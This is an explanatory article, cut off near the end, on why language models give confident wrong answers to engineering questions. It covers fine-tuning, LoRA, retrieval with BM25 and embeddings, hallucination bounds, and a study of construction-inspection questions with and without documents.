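# Factual errors by language models on engineering questions, and how retrieval and web search correct them

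## Domain-specific models and how retrieval works

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Engineers now ask these models questions they used to take to a handbook or a senior colleague, such as what a clause in a standard requires, how thick a cable must be, or at what temperature an alloy softens. The answers are fluent but often wrong. Developers have two main remedies, which many systems combine. They can train a model further on the texts of one technical field, which makes it a domain-specific model. They can also leave the model unchanged and add retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents or on the web and gives them to the model along with the question.

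### Knowledge in the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token at each position. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token becomes slightly more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model contains only these weights, not a collection of documents it can search.

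The weights nevertheless store facts. A model predicts what follows "aluminium melts at" more accurately if its weights favour 660 °C, and training adjusts them that way if the fact appears often enough. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, or parameters, without looking anything up.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, measured what models know from training alone by asking them questions with no accompanying text. They called this closed-book question answering, after exams that students take from memory. They acknowledged that training doesn't guarantee a model will learn any given fact, and that nobody can inspect the weights to trace an answer's source or remove an outdated fact. Later research has eased that last limitation. According to the survey of earlier work in *Incompressible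 Knowledge Probes* (2026), a network's feed-forward layers act as a kind of key-value memory, where researchers can locate and edit individual facts. Editing individual facts is still much more limited than updating a model with a new edition of a standard.

### Training a model for one field

The most direct way to specialise a model is to continue pre-training it on text from the field, which requires no questions or answer key. Pak and Barati Farimani (2026) did this for additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing, in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*. They took openly available models and trained them further to predict the next token, using around 50 million tokens from journal articles.

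Developers often follow it with fine-tuning, or go straight to fine-tuning and skip the extra reading. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions with good answers attached. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used multiple-choice questions from the licensing of people who run nuclear reactors. For each question X a stronger model wrote an explanation that ended in the correct option, and the training then minimised this quantity:

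loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, X)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the explanation. The loss is small when the model gives each one a high probability, given the question and the tokens before it. The sum excludes the question's tokens, so the model is trained only to answer questions.

A common rule of thumb is that continued pre-training determines what a model knows and fine-tuning on instructions controls how it responds. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on adapting the DeepSeek-V4 models, states this rule explicitly. The division is not strict, because fine-tuning data can also contain domain knowledge, as several thousand worked answers about reactor physics would.

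Both kinds of training are expensive if every weight may change, and most developers of engineering models cannot afford it for a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, gets round this. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. For an input x the layer now computes

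h = W₀x + BAx

with a constant scaling factor on the second term. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original left off. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the value that Hwang and colleagues chose, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, which is less than one per cent. When training ends, the developer can add BA into W₀ once and for all, and the finished model runs no slower than before.

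LoRA limits how many parameters are trained, regardless of the training text. *Customized Generative AI Agent for Transportation Engineering Practice* (2026) describes how to use it for continued pre-training, and Hwang and colleagues used it to train on questions and answers.

Researchers disagree about whether to train a model on a field's texts at all. Bornea, Ayed and colleagues (2025), who work on mobile network standards in *Telco-oRAG*, object that training mixes new knowledge with everything else in the weights. When a new release of a standard appears, the developer has to train again and has no clean way to remove the old rule. Pak and Barati Farimani argue for training because a field's knowledge is mostly static, found in textbooks and journal articles, and because retrieval takes up space in the prompt with every request. They also grant that retrieval suits material that changes,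 such as machine logs. Both arguments hold for the texts they concern, since telecoms specifications are revised while the physics of a melt pool stays the same.

### From question to prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's prompt, the text it receives, before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. It combined a text generator, whose weights it called parametric memory, with a non-parametric memory, an index of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The generator and the part of the system that encodes the question were trained together. Most current systems skip this joint training and change only the prompt of an already trained model.

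Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into chunks, short pieces that it stores and retrieves as units. Samsami and Sayed (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*, cut construction inspection documents into chunks of up to 700 characters, with a 300-character overlap between neighbours. A cut can fall in the middle of a requirement, and a large enough overlap keeps the sentence whole in at least one chunk. Hwang and colleagues split the same nuclear handbooks in two ways, into fixed windows of 1,000 characters with a 200-character overlap and into chunks that follow the handbooks' own headings and average about 1,435 characters. Chunk size is a compromise, because a very short chunk may contain a torque value but lose the heading that gives the bolt size, while a long one mixes several topics and takes up more of the prompt.

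Next, the software builds an index of the chunks. An index for ranking by words records how often each word occurs in each chunk. An index for ranking by meaning stores one list of numbers per chunk. The result is a document store, a fixed collection of chosen documents that is ready to search.

The system turns each question into a search query, often by using the question unchanged. Hwang and colleagues sent the question together with all four answer options, which gives the ranking more words to match. In a longer pipeline for telecoms, Bornea and colleagues first rephrased the question and spelled out its abbreviations.

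The system then scores every chunk against the query and keeps the few that score highest. Samsami and Sayed kept five, while Hwang and colleagues kept four totaling at most 7,000 characters. The system copies these chunks into the prompt along with the question, and the model generates its answer token by token, as usual.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so the system is easy to update. Lewis and colleagues replaced an index of Wikipedia from December 2016 with one from December 2018 without retraining. The same weights still produce every word of the answer. The retrieved passages change the probabilities of those words, usually a great deal, but the model can still misread the passages or fall back on parametric knowledge.

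### Ranking by words and ranking by meaning

Everything downstream depends on which chunks come out on top. Two scoring methods do most of this work.

BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Hwang and colleagues used this version, for a query Q and a chunk D:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(q) × (k₁ + 1) × f(q, D) / [f(q, D) + K(D)]

K(D) = k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / average length)

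IDF(q) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

The sum runs over the distinct words q in the query. f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in chunk D, |D| is the length of D in words, N is the number of chunks in the store, and n is the number of chunks that contain q. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is high for a word that few chunks contain and close to zero for a word like "the".

The constant k₁ controls how much repeating a word raises the score. At the usual setting of 1.5, in a chunk of average length, one occurrence of a word adds its IDF to the score, two together add 1.43 times the IDF, and ten together add only 2.17 times. The multiplier never passes 2.5, however often the word appears. The constant b, usually 0.75, controls the adjustment for chunk length. Long chunks collect matches simply by containing more words, so a single occurrence in a chunk twice the average length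 adds only 0.69 times the IDF.

Embeddings work differently. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a separate neural network, the embedding model, produces it. Developers train that network so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, whether or not they share vocabulary. The same network converts the question, and the system compares the two lists a and b by cosine similarity:

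cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. Each list represents an arrow in space, and dividing by the arrows' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

This example uses invented values to show how much the results of the two methods can differ. The question is "What torque does an M20 flange bolt need?" (an M20 bolt has a 20-millimetre thread). The store holds three passages of ten words each. Each embedding has two numbers, whereas a real one has hundreds or thousands. The question's embedding is (3, 4).

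| Passage | BM25 | Embedding | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tighten each M16 flange bolt to 160 Nm of torque. | 2.43 | (12, 5) | 0.86 |
| B. For M20 fasteners apply a tightening moment of 310 Nm. | 0.98 | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| C. Check the torque wrench yearly and record its torque error. | 0.67 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |

In BM25, K is 1.5 here because all the passages have average length, so a single occurrence of a word adds exactly its IDF to the score. "Torque" occurs in two of the three passages and has an IDF of ln 1.6, or 0.47. "M20", "flange" and "bolt" occur in one passage each and have an IDF of ln 2.67, or 0.98. Passage A contains "torque", "flange" and "bolt", so it scores 0.47 + 0.98 + 0.98 = 2.43. Passage B uses the words "fasteners" and "tightening moment", so it shares only "M20" with the question and scores 0.98. Passage C contains "torque" twice and scores 1.43 × 0.47 = 0.67.

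The dot product of the question and passage B is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The question's cosine similarity with passage A is 56/65, or 0.86.

Only passage B answers the question. Cosine similarity ranks it first, but BM25 ranks the passage about the smaller bolt first. If the system uses BM25 and passes only the top chunk to the model, the model receives 160 Nm, a precise figure from a genuine document but for the wrong bolt.

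The embeddings in the table were chosen to suit the example. A real embedding model may well place M16 and M20 very close together, since they appear in similar sentences, and then the exact match on "M20" distinguishes the right passage from the wrong one. The size of the store also matters. Suppose it holds 1,000 chunks, of which 400 contain "torque", 400 "flange" and 400 "bolt", but only 10 contain "M20". The IDF of "M20" rises to 4.56, while that of each common word is 0.92. Passage B now beats passage A under BM25 too, by 4.56 to 2.75.

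The textbook section *Okapi BM25* describes an alternative IDF that turns negative when a word occurs in more than half of the documents, which can be a problem in very small stores. In the three-passage store, it would give "torque" a weight of −0.51, so passages would lose points for mentioning torque. The version above prevents this by adding 1 inside the logarithm.

Hwang and colleagues chose BM25 because anyone can reproduce its ranking from the documents alone, without a particular embedding model or version. Samsami and Sayed chose embeddings, and other developers run both methods and combine the results.

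### Searching the live web

Web search follows the same basic steps, but it draws on the open web rather than a selected collection. Pages appear, change and vanish, so a test repeated a month later may run on different text. The results can include both a manufacturer's data sheet and a forum post that quotes a number from memory. Standards that publishers sell may not be on the open web.

A search engine ranks pages by methods that its users cannot inspect or adjust. The system built by Bornea and colleagues sends the query to public search engines and gets back a ranked list of addresses with snippets, which are short extracts from the pages. It downloads the pages and takes a 250-token paragraph around each snippet. A language model then marks the paragraphs as relevant or irrelevant, batch by batch, until there are enough relevant ones for the prompt.

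Many newer systems let the model run the search itself. Pak and Barati Farimani describe one such pattern, ReAct (short for "reason and act"). The model writes a thought about what it needs, then a command, such as a search for a phrase. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the prompt as an observation. The model uses that result to write its next thought, and the cycle repeats until the model issues a command to finish or reaches a set limit. If the first search for the M20 bolt returns different torques for different strength grades, the model can add the grade to its query and search again, whereas a single-pass system can use only its first results. The loop also works on a document store, but it matters more on the web, where a first query can return almost anything.

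### Whole documents and the four test conditions

Retrieval exists partly because models could once take in only a few pages at a time. The limit on how much text a model can process at once, its context window, has since grown to hundreds of pages, so for many documents the simplest approach is to paste in the whole thing. This avoids having to choose a chunk size or ranking formula, and the risk that the ranking will miss the decisive paragraph. However, it makes prompts much longer. Five chunks of 700 characters come to 3,500 characters at most, a page or two of print. In the study by Samsami and Sayed, a 247-page manual made prompts of roughly 175,000 tokens, which proved too long in trial runs, so they left it out of the whole-document test. Pasting in a whole document also requires someone to know in advance which document contains the answer.

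Studies of factual accuracy therefore compare up to four conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives with the question | What selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, or unaided | Nothing | Nothing |
| Document store | The best-ranked chunks from a fixed, chosen collection | A ranking method that the researchers set |
| Web search | Passages from the live internet | A search engine, often with queries that the model writes |
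| Full document | The complete text of one document | The researchers, who know the source |

Both domain-specific and general models can be given any of these tests. Training and retrieval are separate variables, and a fair comparison changes one at a time. Samsami and Sayed criticize much of the earlier work in construction, including their own, for comparing a retrieval system built on one model with different models that had no retrieval, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the documents. They instead gave the same questions to the same models in each condition and compared the answers question by question.

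## Why specialised questions draw confident wrong answers

An unaided model can answer a technical question only from its weights, where the fact it needs may be missing or hard to elicit. Models often answer anyway, because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know". Further training in a field can add new facts but also damage those already learned. Engineering documents pose additional problems because publishers charge for many of them, committees revise them every few years, and the same term can mean different things in different standards.

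### Facts that appear once in training

A model can learn spelling from patterns it meets millions of times, but the catalogue number of a pump seal follows no pattern, so the model can give it reliably only if the training text contained it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) calculated how many errors such facts must cause in a base model, which has had only pre-training. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods.

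The proof assumes an idealised world of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely candidates and independent of every other answer. Each answer can be written in only one way. The training text contains no errors, although it may contain "I don't know", which counts as valid. The questions people later ask follow the same distribution as those in the training text.

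Take N training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the examples answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on these examples has

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong candidates for any question, and δ measures miscalibration on the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives those answers, weighted by how often each question occurs, and their share of the training distribution. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

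Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements, each giving a spare part's code, out of 1,000 possible codes, and 20 million parts appear exactly once. Then sr is 0.20 and m is 999, so the second term is 0.002. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015. A base model with δ = 0 therefore gets at least 18% of the codes wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about sr, here 20%, so the bound is nearly tight. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would fall below zero, so the formula is informative only for very large bodies of text.

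The share of facts seen only once estimates how often the next fact will be new. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If one statement in five concerns a part that appears nowhere else, roughly one in five further statements will concern a part that has not appeared yet. A guess about such a part has one chance in 1,000 of being right. The model could produce "I don't know", but a base model imitates its training text, which usually gives a code at that point.

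The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem by using the model as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. It tests the classifier on a set of statements, half of them true and half false. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus small corrections. If a part was not in the training data, the model can't distinguish true codes for it from false ones, so it misclassifies half the statements and gets nearly every code wrong when writing.

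Some engineering facts, such as part codes and clause numbers, fit these assumptions well. Others follow physical regularities. Thicker cables carry more current, for example, so a model may come close to a rating it has never seen. Errors on these facts are typically smaller, but small errors are harder to spot than large ones, and 45 mm still does not meet a standard that requires 50 mm.

Rarity also affects details more than names. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models for long answers with citations and found that the models misreported what a source contained far more often than they invented a source. It suggests that this may be because titles recur all over the web, while the fine detail appears only in the full text. A technical standard is an extreme case, because thousands of tender documents may cite its number but only the standard contains the table of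 limits.

Rarity does not explain all of these errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of their work, that book and article references recur widely, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, who counted a fact as known only if a model answered consistently across different phrasings. They found that recall was a bigger obstacle than storage. An engineer may therefore get the right value with one wording of a question and a wrong value with another.

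### When guessing pays

The rare-fact bound covers base models, which developers train much further before release. They could teach a model to abstain by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this kind of grading.

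A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct should give it only if the expected score is positive:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. The two pt terms cancel and leave p > t.

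At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (It is misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper, which would put the threshold at two thirds, and corrected in the 2026 version.) If a model is 60% sure of a cable diameter, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, where any guess is worth making.

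In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and added a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%. It also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so the safer system would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. The other three models also gave fewer correct answers with the safeguard.

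The researchers then put the scoring rule into the question. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always output "I don't know" would have scored higher. This is good evidence that the models were overconfident and that accuracy scores favour guessing. The experiment did not measure how far developers have followed those scores when building their models, which is harder to know.

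Hallucination is not inevitable. A system that used only a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, makes the same point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a grader who gives no credit for abstention still rewards a guess when a search returns nothing useful. How confident a model should be before it answers also depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

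### Half-known facts

Wrong answers do not seem to come from ignorance alone. If they did, models should do worst on questions about things that do not exist, but Fan and colleagues found the opposite in a short-answer experiment. This was a side study to their main benchmark of long conversations, where even the best system with web search made unsupported claims about 30% of the time. They count a statement as hallucinated if neither the model's training nor the documents in its prompt support it.

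The experiment had 350 questions on arts, geography, history, research and science. In arts and research, the team could control how well known the subject was. Half of those questions were about research papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. The other half used the same templates but asked about papers and artworks the team had invented. Each group contained 50 questions.

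Models tended to make up answers about the niche items and were more likely to abstain on the invented ones. The subject area made little difference. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training text, so the model can detect that it is unfamiliar. A niche item leaves enough traces to make an answer seem possible, but too few to make it correct. They call this a "dangerous middle zone" and connect it to the incentive to guess, since a guess about a real item has some chance of being right.

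This explanation is a hypothesis, because the team did not measure how often each item appeared in any training text. The behaviour can also vary by model. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more in its "thinking" mode, where it writes out intermediate reasoning before answering, and the difference was largest on niche items. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

Many engineering questions fall in this middle zone. A question about clause 7.3.2 of a real but little-quoted standard resembles the niche questions more than the invented ones. The model's training data probably included the standard's number, its subject and several similar standards, which is enough for the model to produce a plausible clause. A cautious user who tests the model with a made-up standard number could therefore overestimate how often it abstains on questions about real standards.

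### What training in the field can do to answers

One apparent remedy is to train the model further on questions from the field. Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B, a small chat model from 2023, and 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. They chose this material because the model had probably not seen it in pre-training. They trained the model using a form of LoRA, with four passes over the data.

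The trained model's answers to test questions averaged 86.1 words, compared with 47.6 in the reference answers. They contained an average of 2.36 domain-specific words, compared with an expected 1.58. GPT-4, acting as judge, graded 43.88% of the answers as correct, 37.75% as correct with unnecessary details and 18.36% as wrong. The test questions were very similar to the training questions, so the overall score of about 82% correct measures how well the model handled familiar material.

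The longer, more technical answers could easily impress a reader, but they contained fewer domain words per hundred than the reference answers (about 2.7 against 3.3), so the extra vocabulary came from the extra length. The figures also compare the model with reference answers rather than with the same model before training, so Llama-2 may have been just as wordy to begin with.

The more informative test covered 39 functions and parameters that were new to the model. Porwal and colleagues divided them into items whose purpose a reader could guess from the name, such as "cancel_job", and items with less revealing names, such as "test_cache". Each item had to pass one stage before moving to the next.

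| Stage | Guessable names (23) | Other names (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Model describes the function correctly | 20 | 3 |
| Model names it when given a task | 9 | 0 |
| Model picks it out from similar names | 1 | 0 |
| Model relates it to an equivalent in other software | 0 | 0 |

The model had apparently learned how answers about Lamini sound and inferred much of the rest from the names. The team used one small, old model and little data, so a larger model might do better. Still, judging a domain-specific model by questions close to its training set can be misleading.

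*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of whether such training also harms what a model already knows. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each factual question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

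The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to known ones. Once it had learned them, its errors on the other questions rose roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. In the worst case, when the model was trained only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, its accuracy on questions it had originally answered reliably was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% if training stopped early. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage, but both remedies leave the model without most of the new facts an engineering firm wanted to teach it.

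*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu et al., 2025) examines how training on new facts damages a model's recall of facts it already knew. The study used invented people with four attributes each, including a birth year and a university, to control exactly what the model had seen. When every training fact about one attribute was new, the model's accuracy on that attribute for people it already knew fell by more than half. The same number of new facts did less harm when mixed with known ones. The trained model also gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words. Including a small amount of known material near the end of training repaired much of this.

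In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat hallucination as forgetting, which they define as wrongly answering a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. As a small model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew that were not in the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

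Self-distillation reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts to about 2 points. This method keeps a frozen copy of the model from an early stage of training and adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from the copy's. The model still learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty. LoRA and the other methods that restrict changes to the weights gave much less protection, with final accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

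The cause seems to be confusion between similar names. After the model learned that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, it made new mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random identifiers replaced the city-like names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. Engineering designations fall between these two cases. The steel grades P355GH and P355NH look alike and belong to related materials, so they might interfere with each other as place names do, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test such codes.

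There is also good evidence that fine-tuning can improve accuracy. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models on four tasks, including the classification of crystal systems. Where the answer was a word or symbol, the models were inaccurate and inconsistent across attempts until fine-tuning made their answers consistent and correct. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the reactor operator questions. These results are compatible with the forgetting experiments, because they measure performance only on the kind of question that the training covered and would not reveal damage to other facts.

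### Paywalls, editions and names

Engineering facts, unlike most general knowledge, are often kept in documents that are not freely available. A model's training text may include only fragments of a licensed standard, quoted in lecture notes and forum posts, and none of a company's test reports. These gaps are hard to measure from outside because few developers disclose what their models were trained on. They should be largest for the values an engineer is likely to look up, because summaries tend to quote a standard's purpose and omit its tables.

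Language models can get even freely available facts wrong. In *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025) studied ten open base models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They report the melting points that three of the smaller models, with 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters, gave for the chemical elements. The prompt began with the value of pi and the melting temperature of ice, each followed by an end marker, so that the model would continue with a number in the same format.

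The larger models gave more correct values, but all three models supplied a melting point for helium, which does not solidify at normal pressure however cold it gets, and for elements that decay too quickly for anyone to measure one. The prompt contributed to these errors, because both of its examples contained a number. Ehrenhofer and colleagues note that telling the model to return "NaN" ("not a number") when no value exists can reduce them. Current commercial models are far larger and have had much more training, so these error rates do not apply to them. The example still shows how readily a model supplies a value when the question implies that one exists.

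Material names cause trouble in two ways. First, common words such as "iron" and "silver" also appear in phrases like "iron will" and "silver bullet", and Ehrenhofer and colleagues expect this everyday use to blur what the model associates with the metals. Second, one material may have a trade name, a chemical formula and several registry numbers. Stainless steel 304, for example, is 1.4301 in the European numbering system. If a data sheet gives a property under one name and the question uses another, the model has to connect the two to use the fact. The rare-fact argument covers only facts with a single written form, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact has several.

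Requirements in standards change, although Ehrenhofer and colleagues treat knowledge of materials as timeless, which is reasonable for a melting point. Suppose an old edition sets a minimum thickness of 40 mm, the current one sets 50 mm, and nine out of ten texts that quote the rule predate the change. A base model that matches the frequencies in its training text will answer "40 mm" nine times out of ten. Asking it twice and checking for agreement gives little protection, because the two answers agree 82% of the time, and in 81 of every 82 such cases both give the outdated value.

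Some definitions of hallucination don't cover an answer that repeats a withdrawn requirement. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, on which the rare-fact bound builds, a fact is whatever the source documents can contain, with no separate notion of truth. The answer is faithful to its sources in that sense, but a design that follows it still fails inspection.

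Some questions have no single right answer until the user names the standard. A 10-gauge wire is 2.59 mm thick in the American Wire Gauge and 3.25 mm in the British Standard Wire Gauge. If the question mentions neither, either figure could be correct, and a confident answer may be wrong for the person asking. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases outside their theory because the error depends on context that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The model should ask which gauge the user means instead of guessing or saying "I don't know".

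## Construction inspection in Connecticut: measuring what documents add

Highway inspectors check work against state specifications, project drawings and federal safety rules, often under time pressure. The right answer can differ between sites. In June and July 2026, Samsami and Sayed asked three language models 70 inspection questions, with and without the governing documents. The comparison is fair because only the information in the prompt changes. The scores still need careful interpretation, for reasons common to most tests of technical knowledge.

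### The same questions with and without documents

The study tests each model with and without documents, which removes the flaw in the researchers' earlier comparison of different models. If one model scores 4 with documents and a different model scores 3 without them, the one-point difference may come from the documents, the models, or both.

The questions come from seven public documents issued by the Connecticut Department of Transportation, the Federal Highway Administration and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The researchers wrote ten questions for each document and took the reference answers almost word for word from the text. Sixty-six questions ask for something the document states directly, such as how far scaffold planks must overlap. The other four require the reader to combine provisions, so the study mainly tests looking things up.

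Samsami and Sayed tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose small and mid-sized models because an agency could afford to give them to its whole workforce. All three received the same instructions, including one to indicate when an answer was unavailable. Each model answered closed-book, then with the five best-ranked chunks, then with the complete document. One manual was too long for the full-document condition, so there were 600 answers in total.

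For each model and each question i, the gain from documents is

dᵢ = score with documents − closed-book score

A question's difficulty moves both scores in the same direction, so its effect largely cancels out in the average of these gains. Differences between models don't affect the average either, because each gain compares scores from the same model.

### Four ways to score an answer

Three of the study's scores compare an answer with the reference automatically. Token F1 counts shared words. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

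F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

This equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. ROUGE-L uses the same formula but counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

One question in the study is about the diameter of a tie-off cable, the line to which workers attach their safety harnesses. The reference answer is "a 3/8" diameter tie off cable", which has six words if the inch mark is ignored and hyphenated words are split. The table shows scores for four possible answers. The first is Gemini's answer when given retrieved chunks, and the other three are invented for comparison.

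| Answer | Correct? | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3/8-inch diameter tie-off cable is used for fall protection. | Yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The cable diameter is 3/8 inch. | Yes | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3/8 inch | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A 5/8-inch diameter tie-off cable is used for fall protection. | No | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The wrong answer scores higher than two of the correct ones because the only word that matters to the inspector gets no more weight than "cable". The third automatic score, semantic similarity, is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the reference. Paraphrasing lowers it less, but a wrong digit may barely change it.

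Samsami and Sayed therefore relied mainly on a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each answer a whole number from 1 to 5 on four criteria, which the researchers combined as

score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × relevance + 0.15 × clarity + 0.10 × terminology

Accuracy makes up only half of the score, and a fluent false answer can score well on the rest. An answer rated 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else scores 0.5 + 1.25 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 3.0, so an average of 2.6 does not mean that a model was about half right. The share of answers rated 1 or 2 for accuracy, which the study treats as factually unacceptable, is easier to interpret.

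A licensed professional engineer rated 75 of the answers to check the judge, without knowing which model or condition had produced them. The engineer's and judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They differed by 0.60 points on average and were within one point of each other for 82.7% of the answers. The judge was stricter by an average of 0.41 points, so the engineer might well have found fewer answers unacceptable.

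That is enough agreement to detect a gain of more than a point. It is weaker evidence for small differences, because the 75 answers include both closed-book and document-based replies, and any reasonable judge would rank most of the document-based ones higher. The study also used only one engineer, so it cannot show how much two engineers would have disagreed.

### How much the documents added

| Model | Closed-book | RAG | Full document | Unacceptable with RAG |
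|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.64 | 4.12 | 4.42 | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.74 | 4.17 | 4.45 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.64 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 19% |

Without documents, between 56% and 64% of each model's answers were unacceptable. Retrieval improved the score on 77% to 87% of the questions, depending on the model. It raised Claude's score by an average of 1.48 points, with a standard deviation of 1.00. The standard error is 1.00/√70, or 0.12, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.24 to 1.72. This treats the questions as independent, but the gains on ten questions about the same document may well be correlated. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, but not nearly large enough to put the gain in doubt.

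Full documents lead RAG by almost 0.3 points in the table, but about half of that lead arises because the full-document averages leave out the longest manual, which was also the hardest document for RAG. On the 60 questions that both methods could handle, the lead was 0.17 points for Claude, 0.11 for GPT and 0.15 for Gemini, and only Claude's was statistically significant. The full documents took about 31,000 tokens per question, roughly 35 times the 900 taken by RAG's chunks. Samsami and Sayed conclude that pasting in the whole text suits short documents and occasional use, while an agency with a large library should use RAG. The token counts support this conclusion more clearly than the scores do.

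They also report that documents made the three models more alike, and suggest that agencies can choose between vendors on price and data terms. The evidence for this is weak because it rests on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that divides the spread of the scores by their average and so tends to fall when every score rises. The gap between the best and worst models' average scores grew from about 0.1 points closed-book to 0.2 with RAG. An agency would also notice the difference between 7% and 19% unacceptable answers.

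The gain varied more by document than by model:

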